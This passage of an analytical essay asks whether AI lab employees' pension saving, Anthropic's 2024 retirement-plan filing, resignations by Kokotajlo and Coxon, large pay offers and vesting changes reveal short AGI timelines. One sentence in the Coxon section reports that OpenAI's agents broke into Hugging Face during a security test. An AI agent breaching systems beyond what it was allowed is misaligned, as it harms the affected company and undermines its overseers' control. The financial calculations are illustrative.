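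His headline claimed that nobody in the organisation paid into a pension at all, but the researcher had not told him that. British employers must automatically enrol most of their staff in a pension, and the usual minimum contribution is 8% of a band of earnings, with at least 3% from the employer. If the colleagues paid the minimum, they were still saving, though they gave up some tax relief.

Musk, who runs an AI lab, has told people not to bother saving for retirement, advice that Schrager (2026) rejects in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*. But Musk's advice is not evidence of what xAI's staff do with their pay.

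### Who is still saving?

Several people who replied to the London story were still paying into their pensions. One joked that people who work on preventing global catastrophes can think of their pension as a bonus for doing the job well.

In a separate online discussion, someone whose AGI timeline had shortened by about 20 years within a few months compared the experience to a terminal diagnosis. They sought counselling, spent more freely, threw more parties, donated only to work on reducing extinction risk and began moving into an AI career. They also kept saving for retirement, so an outsider who saw only their pension would not have known that their timeline had changed.

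These people chose to comment, so they can't show how common saving is among people with short timelines, and there is no sign that any of them worked at a lab. They do show that someone who sincerely expects AGI soon may keep saving.

Newspapers are unlikely to report on a researcher who expects AGI soon but still puts 4% of her salary into an index fund. One who has stopped saving for retirement makes a better story, so press coverage would make people who expect AGI soon look less likely to save than they are.

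### Why a pension is a poor test of a short timeline

An Australian who replied to the London story had come to regret every dollar they had paid into their pension. The recent news of Google's Gemini 1.5 and, to a lesser extent, OpenAI's video generator Sora had made them doubt that AGI could take several more decades. It had less effect on their median timeline (the date by which they thought AGI more likely than not).

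The chance that AGI won't arrive before retirement matters much more for a pension than the median forecast does. Suppose two 35-year-old American engineers both see a 50% chance of AGI within five years, so their timelines are equally short by the usual definition, and both think AGI would make money useless. They must wait 24½ years to reach 59½, when the penalty for withdrawing retirement savings ends. One thinks that if AGI takes longer than five years it will still come soon afterwards, and sees only a 3% chance of reaching 59½ without it. The other thinks a delay would mean researchers had hit a serious obstacle, and sees a 30% chance. In the simple model of saving with no other income, the first should save about 3% of her wealth and the second 23%.

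People with much longer timelines can also have a reason to cut their pension saving. In June 2023 the London story's writer asked guests at an AI governance event to put notes on a chart of their forecasts. The largest group centred on a 25% chance of catastrophe in around 20 years, and the next largest on about 75% in around seven years. If catastrophe is the only thing that would make money useless, then under the same model the first group should save 43% instead of 50%, and the second 20%. Skipping a pension therefore suggests that someone expects a transformed or ruined world by the 2050s, but it can't show that they expect AGI by 2031. Soares's remark doesn't give a date either.

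Some people have reasons not to save that are unrelated to AI. One argument in the forum discussion *How much money should we be saving for retirement* is that a person is only a chain of connected memories and intentions, so saving for yourself in 40 years is rather like saving for a stranger. Someone who accepts this might save for a retirement less than ten years away, but not for a more distant one.

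### Taking the match and withdrawing it early

Suppose an engineer at Anthropic earns $300,000 and contributes 4% of it, or $12,000, to the company's 401(k). The company adds another $12,000, which belongs to her immediately. Some employers instead attach a vesting schedule to their contributions, as the US Department of Labor's *401(k) Plans For Small Businesses* explains.

Assume her marginal income tax rate is 40% now and later, her investments don't grow, and she withdraws everything before age 59½.

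| | Takes the $12,000 as salary | Contributes it, then withdraws early |
|---|---|---|
| Before tax | $12,000 | $24,000 |
| Income tax at 40% | $4,800 | $9,600 |
| 10% penalty | None | $2,400 |
| Left to spend | $7,200 | $12,000 |

She ends up with two-thirds more money even after paying the penalty. California charges a further 2.5% for early withdrawal, which would leave her with $11,400. If she withdrew the money during a year without a salary, she would pay less tax.

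However, she can't withdraw the money whenever she likes. Anthropic's plan pays out only when a member retires, dies, becomes disabled, leaves the company, suffers financial hardship or reaches 59½, so she would probably have to change jobs to get the money early.

An employee who values a dollar equally now and later should take her employer's retirement match unless she thinks there is more than a 40% chance that money will be useless by the time she leaves the job. An engineer with a five-year timeline who is sure that AGI will make money useless passes 40% if she expects to stay for more than about three years and eight months. If she thinks money would still be useful in half of the futures with AGI, she passes it only after more than 11 years. Refusing the match is therefore reasonable for someone who is confident about both AGI and its effect on money and who intends to stay in her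 job, but it is a mistake for most other people who expect AGI soon.

Contributing more than the 4% that Anthropic matches can leave the engineer worse off if she withdraws the money early. If she puts in another $12,000 and withdraws it early, she keeps $6,000, compared with $7,200 if she had taken it as salary. Tax-free growth would eventually make up for the penalty, but if she would otherwise pay 25% tax on her gains, her investments would have to triple first, which takes about 16 years at 7% a year.

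### Roth accounts

She can avoid most of this loss with a Roth account, in which she pays income tax on the money before contributing it and usually pays no tax on withdrawals in old age. The blogger jefftk (2024) argues in *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* that people who avoid retirement accounts because they expect AI to make them rich or kill them are often making a mistake, at least in the United States.

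Money in a Roth account is easier to withdraw early than most people think. When a worker leaves her job, she can move a workplace Roth account into an individual one and withdraw her contributions without tax or a penalty. She can also avoid the penalty on the growth by taking roughly equal payments every year, although she may still owe income tax on it. One commenter on the thread about shortened timelines thought a Roth account was better than an ordinary savings account even for someone certain that the world would end by 2030. This is nearly right, but a worker may have to leave her employer before she can withdraw money from a workplace account.

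Avoiding tax on growth is worth more than it seems, because the tax also applies to growth that only keeps up with inflation. Suppose $10,000 grows at 7% a year for ten years while prices rise 3% a year. It becomes about $19,700, and a 23.8% tax on the gain is about $2,300. Only about $6,200 of the gain is growth beyond inflation, so the tax takes 37% of that real growth.

Retirement accounts also have legal protections that might be useful if AGI goes badly for workers. jefftk notes that creditors generally can't take money in a 401(k) after a lawsuit, and that bankruptcy law also protects retirement savings. Public benefit programs usually don't count these accounts when deciding who is poor enough to qualify. If AI destroyed many jobs and the government helped only people with little money, an engineer with $200,000 in a retirement account might qualify while a colleague with the same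 amount in a bank might not. Nobody knows what rules a future government would write, but an engineer who fears losing her wages has a reason to prefer the retirement account.

jefftk recommends these accounts only for long-term savings. Someone who will soon need a deposit for a house should keep the money elsewhere. First-time buyers can take up to $10,000 out of an individual retirement account without the penalty, which is less than 1% of the price of a typical home in San Francisco. Young lab staff who want to buy a home there may save little in a pension for that reason alone.

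### What Anthropic's filing shows

American employers with retirement plans must file public reports on them with the government every year. In October 2025, Anthropic filed its report for 2024, the IRS's *Annual Return/Report of Employee Benefit Plan* (2025), better known as Form 5500.

| | Start of 2024 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Current staff eligible to contribute | 273 | 870 |
| Former staff still in the plan | 9 | 26 |
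| People with money in their accounts | 243 | 803 |
| Total savings | $7.0 million | $34.3 million |

If all 26 former employees had money in their accounts, so did 777 of the 870 current staff (89%), leaving 93 with none. Anthropic enrols new staff automatically at 4% of pay, so anyone who stays out for long must have chosen to. But some of the 93 had probably just arrived, as the plan was gaining about 50 members a month and the balances exclude contributions that Anthropic had taken from December's pay but not yet deposited. The proportion who deliberately stayed out could be 5% or lower.

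If short timelines were common at Anthropic in 2024, the 93 eligible staff without retirement savings could account for only a small share of the people who held them. For example, if half of the eligible staff had short timelines, at least 342 of those 435 people (79%) had retirement savings. Everyone with short timelines could have been without savings only if they made up no more than 11% of eligible staff. So either short timelines were rare, or many people who held them had retirement savings. The second would be unsurprising, because most people with short timelines gained from the employer match, and staff who did nothing were enrolled automatically.

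Anthropic's employees paid $11.1 million into its retirement plan in 2024, and the company paid in $6.5 million. Since Anthropic matches contributions dollar for dollar, about $4.6 million of the employees' money, or 41%, was unmatched. The default contribution may have exceeded the match for some very highly paid staff, because the law limits how much salary an employer can count when matching. But most of the $4.6 million probably came from people who chose to save more than the default.

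The 803 people with savings contributed about $13,800 each on average. The legal limit for people under 50 was $23,000, but at least 560 of them had opened their accounts during the year, so many were probably saving close to the maximum. Staff also moved $8.7 million into the plan from previous employers' plans. This takes some paperwork, which someone who thought the money would never matter would have little reason to do.

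This voluntary saving is better evidence of what staff believed than their participation is. It suggests that many of them thought they had a fair chance of reaching an old age in which money would be useful. It doesn't show that they thought AGI was far away, because people who expect owners to do well after AGI should save as much as they can. If the money went into Roth accounts, which the form doesn't report separately, even people who expected money to become useless would have lost little by saving it there.

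Staff borrowed little from the plan. Members can borrow up to $50,000 from their own accounts and repay it from their salaries, usually within five years. Someone who expected money to become useless soon would have a reason to borrow. At the end of 2024 members owed a total of $94,917, about 0.3% of the plan's savings. This is only slight evidence that few staff were trying to spend their savings before AGI, because most of the accounts were new and well-paid people rarely need such loans.

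The match doesn't show what Anthropic's leaders expected, because employers, including universities, offer such matches to attract staff. MIT's *Supplemental 401(k) Plan* matches contributions dollar for dollar up to 5% of pay, slightly more than Anthropic does.

### What filings can't show

The 2024 filing covers Anthropic when it had fewer than a fifth of its present staff. Newer filings will cover more people but may be harder to interpret, because so many employees have become rich. An employee under 50 can contribute at most $24,500 to a 401(k) in 2026, which is less than 0.25% of a $10 million shareholding. Someone that wealthy can retire on her shares and might not bother with the 401(k), which an outsider could mistake for a belief that AGI is near.

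The form also doesn't separate researchers from recruiters or record anyone's AGI timeline, so an unusually high opt-out rate would be hard to explain. Interpreting it would require comparing it with the rates at other fast-growing technology companies that enrol staff automatically.

OpenAI has a 401(k) plan too, so the same calculations would be possible with its filing. MyPlanIQ's *OPENAI 401(K) PLAN Investment Options* lists the funds that members can choose, but not how many people contribute or how much. The options include target-date funds, which move from shares into bonds as a chosen retirement year approaches, for every fifth year from 2020 to 2070. A filing normally lists how much money the plan holds in each fund. Most people probably accept the fund that matches their age, so these totals would mainly reflect the staff's ages, but an unusual amount in the 2030 and 2035 funds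 might be a sign of short timelines if the workforce is young.

Filings from Google and Meta would be even less useful, because they combine AI researchers with many thousands of people who sell advertising or run data centres. DeepMind is based in London, and its British staff have pensions outside the American reporting system.

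## Have insiders turned down money for reasons that fit short timelines?

A few have. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million when he left OpenAI in 2024, partly, he has said, because of his AI timeline. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, two months before he would have received any shares, because he thought the company was gambling with people's lives. Both seem to have been sincere, but only Kokotajlo linked the financial risk to his timeline. Other researchers accepted very large pay offers, which can also fit a short timeline, because someone who thinks AI will soon do her job has a good reason to earn as much as possible first.

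### Kokotajlo and the exit agreement

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher. When he resigned two years later, he wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or admit that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose all their vested equity, according to a Vox report quoted by Futurism.

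Kokotajlo refused. Time puts the equity at about $2 million. In replies to a forum post by simeon_c, Kokotajlo estimated that it was about 85% of his family's net worth and confirmed that this meant giving up $85 for every $15 they kept. If both figures are right, the family had about $350,000 left.

He said at the time that he wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. About a year later, he gave another reason in his interview with Patel, *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. He thought there would probably be a "crazy superintelligent transformation" by the end of the decade, and he had asked himself whether he would rather have the extra money once it was over. He called this "part of it" and said his family already had plenty of money.

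This is the clearest case of an insider giving up money partly because of a short timeline. But he explained his reasons only later, while publicising *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027, so he may have given his forecast more weight in hindsight than it had in his 2024 decision.

Kokotajlo's forecast also can't have made the sacrifice painless. With log utility and no other income, someone who sees a 50% chance that money will become useless should find losing 85% of his wealth about as bad as someone without such doubts would find losing 61%. Even at an 80% chance, it would be about as bad as losing 32%. Kokotajlo could earn more money, which made the loss easier to bear, but he must have cared a lot about being able to speak.

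Most former employees signed, according to another Vox report quoted by Pixel Envy. In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI gave the employee seven days to decide. Kokotajlo told Patel that some of his friends had signed on their last day without reading everything. He imagined that many others signed thinking they could criticise the company anyway and trusting it not to sue. Some of these people may therefore have signed even though their timelines were as short as his.

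Kokotajlo expected a small news story, but Vox's reporting caused an uproar and OpenAI employees objected. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company told former staff on 23 May 2024 that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. So he seems to have kept his equity, although it is unclear whether he has since sold any.

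The sacrifice is still good evidence that he was sincere, because he had taken legal advice and did not know that OpenAI would back down. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, told Patel he saw it as a very strong sign of honesty. But an honest forecaster can still be wrong about when AGI will arrive.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had fired shortly before, may have made a similar choice. As Kokotajlo understands it, Aschenbrenner had been there for less than a year and had no vested equity, and OpenAI offered to let some of it vest if he signed. Aschenbrenner refused. Since OpenAI was offering him something extra, it had less reason to reverse its decision, and Kokotajlo believes Aschenbrenner lost the money for good.

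### Coxon's last two months

Coxon, a 27-year-old, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because he thought Anthropic took safety more seriously, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. He switched from pretraining to safety research a week before he resigned, but the change did not relieve his "feeling of impending doom". He said the financial cost had hardly affected his decision.

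Coxon also saw an advantage in leaving Anthropic without shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Lab staff who warn that AI is dangerously powerful are often accused of advertising it, and Coxon could answer that accusation. But he still owned equity in OpenAI, so he had some conflict of interest. That equity probably also made it easier for him to leave Anthropic without shares.

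How much Coxon gave up is not public. OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Quartz. If his stock pay was similar, he would have received about $750,000 of shares by staying two more months. He also lost all the shares due to vest later, but so does anyone who resigns early.

A short timeline alone doesn't explain well why Coxon gave up that $750,000. If there is a 50% chance of AGI within five years, the chance that it arrives in the next two months is only about 2%. Someone who expected money to become useless by 2030 could still have waited, collected the shares, and then spent the money or given it to safety research.

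Coxon may have resigned in September because he thought it was a good moment to speak. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. In his resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* carries in Turkish, he argued that warnings like this had made it more feasible for American labs to agree on a slower pace. He also urged other researchers to imagine what the next few years would be like. Someone who thinks labs are about to build superintelligence has more reason to speak in September than in November, so his decision not to wait is slightly better evidence of a short timeline than the money he lost.

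His other reasons were about how the companies were behaving. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, but he expected the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. Someone who thought AGI was 15 years away could also resign over that.

### People who share the fear and stay

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. Hubinger estimated a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, assuming no stronger regulation or coordinated slowdown between labs. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% on the same assumption, Free Press Journal reports. Both men worked at AI labs at the time.

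Quitting over safety is good evidence that someone is afraid, but staying is only weak evidence that they are not. If 2% of the staff who fear extinction resigned over it in a given year, and 0.1% of the others resigned giving the same reason, a resignation would have a likelihood ratio of 20. Staying would have a ratio of 0.98/0.999, or about 0.98, which would barely change an outsider's estimate.

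In his thread, Coxon suggested that many people stay at OpenAI because they have not fully absorbed the risks, and that people stay at Anthropic because they are racing less responsible rivals, a reason Samuel Marks has also given. If Coxon is right about Anthropic, a short timeline could make staff more determined to stay, because they would think the race was about to be decided.

Departures are also a poor way to count fearful staff. In August 2024 Kokotajlo said that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of superintelligent AI had left in the previous several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). But unlike Kokotajlo, researchers who left after OpenAI's message in May did not have to choose between their vested equity and the freedom to criticise the company. One of them, Steven Adler, called the race to AGI a risky gamble (Nolan, 2025).

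### Leaving with the shares

Mills notes that other researchers, particularly at Google, have resigned over safety after years of work, presumably once their stock had vested. They may have been as worried as Coxon, but they gave up less money by leaving, so their departures are weaker evidence of worry.

Andrew Ho, who could not sell his vested OpenAI shares, also left a lab early but doubts that a breakthrough is near. He quit in July 2026 after eight months, holding about $700,000 of shares (Roytburg, 2026, *‘I’m just stuck’*). He thinks the frontier labs are overvalued, and he advised his former colleagues to sell whenever they could. He thought it "somewhat implausible" that OpenAI's valuation would double after a listing, and plausible that it would halve.

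Ho said most of his colleagues felt comfortable with the labs' huge spending because they expected recursive self-improvement. He disagrees because he thinks AI models lack "research taste", meaning they are bad at proposing experiments and recognising which results matter. He left to start a company that creates training data for work that is hard to check. Leaving also meant giving up any unvested equity, so a sceptic who leaves to start a business can make the same sacrifice as someone who expects short timelines and leaves out of guilt.

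### Very large offers

In the summer of 2025, Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg began offering leading researchers and executives at rival companies hundreds of millions of dollars, and in rare cases $1 billion. More than 20 OpenAI employees moved to Meta, including Shengjia Zhao, who helped create ChatGPT. These figures come from Al Bayan's *«ثمن الريادة».. 1.5 مليون دولار لكل موظف في «أوبن أيه آي»*, an Arabic summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.

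Meta also recruited startup founders. Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence, which he had founded with OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Andrew Tulloch left Thinking Machines, which he had co-founded. In *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar*, Renbarger and Weber (2026) suggest that founders who leave for bigger companies may prefer the "bird in hand". If so, they left because they doubted their startup's prospects or disliked the risk, and neither reason depends on when AGI will arrive.

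A short timeline often makes no difference to a choice between two offers. An engineer who sees a 13% chance each year that money will become useless should value $100 million, paid in equal installments at the end of each of the next four years, at about $71 million. She should value $20 million on the same schedule at about $14 million, so the first offer is still worth five times as much.

Her forecast matters when one offer pays sooner. She should prefer $30 million today to $40 million spread over those four years, which she would value at less than $29 million. A colleague who never thinks about AGI and is in no hurry for the money should take the $40 million. In August 2025 OpenAI gave some researchers and engineers one-off bonuses, some worth millions of dollars. Such bonuses should appeal to people with short timelines, but also to people who want money soon for other reasons, such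 as buying a house.

Some researchers have a more direct reason to chase high pay. Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026) reports that they fear their bargaining power will shrink as AI automates part of the work of building new models, so they want financial security first. A short timeline should also make a large offer much harder to refuse. For example, a researcher who earns $5 million a year might be offered an extra $20 million to change jobs. The offer would raise her career earnings from $150 million to $170 million if she expects to work for another 30 years, but from $15 million to $35 million if she expects AI to replace her in three.

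Refusals are harder to study than acceptances, because a researcher who declines an offer usually stays in her job and nobody has to announce it. It is also hard to tell whether a refusal reflects short timelines. OpenAI's valuation rose by about 70% between the October 2025 sale of staff shares and August 2026, so an OpenAI researcher who declined a large offer in 2025 may have done well by keeping her unvested shares. Exame says researchers also want computing power, influence over what their company builds and the freedom to follow their own technical approach. Someone who expected AGI within a few years might value that influence above another $50 million, but so might an ambitious scientist with no view on when AGI will arrive.

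Exame reports that several of Meta's expensive recruits left soon after they arrived. They probably gave up unvested pay, possibly more than Coxon did, but no one has taken this as a sign that they expect AGI soon. Dario Amodei has worried that newcomers are joining Anthropic for the money instead of its mission.

### Faster vesting

Most technology companies make new staff wait a year before any of their equity vests. OpenAI cut this wait to six months in April 2025 and ended it that December, and xAI reportedly made a similar change in the summer (Nusca, 2025, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*). Someone who expects AGI in two years should want her shares quickly, so these changes could look like a response to short timelines.

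But it would not help her much. The table shows what a $1 million grant is worth to an employee who is sure that AGI will make money useless and plans to stay until the whole grant has vested. The values are calculated with a constant share price and monthly vesting after any initial wait.

| Vesting terms | 50% chance of AGI within two years | 50% chance of AGI within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Four years, with a one-year wait | $500,000 | $750,000 |
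| Four years, with no wait | $530,000 | $760,000 |
| Two years, with no wait | $710,000 | $870,000 |

Removing the wait speeds up only the first year's shares, and by less than six months on average. Shortening the whole schedule would do much more to attract people with very short timelines.

Sceptics gain almost as much from removing the wait. If one in five new hires leaves during the first year, at times spread evenly through it, those people would keep about an eighth of their grants on average instead of nothing. That is worth 2.5% of a grant to the average new hire, compared with about 3% for the employee with the two-year timeline. OpenAI gave a similar explanation. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025), Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff that the change should encourage new employees to take risks without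 fear of losing their jobs before they received any equity.

Competition for staff explains the rest. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, calls the change an attempt to win the talent war and doubts that it will alter how other startups pay people. Better terms help a lab recruit whether or not anyone there expects AGI.

Vesting rules also affect who seems to have made a sacrifice. Under OpenAI's old one-year wait, Ho would have left with nothing after eight months. If Anthropic had copied OpenAI's new rule, Coxon would have left with about four months' worth of shares, and his resignation would have looked less costly even though his beliefs would have been the same.
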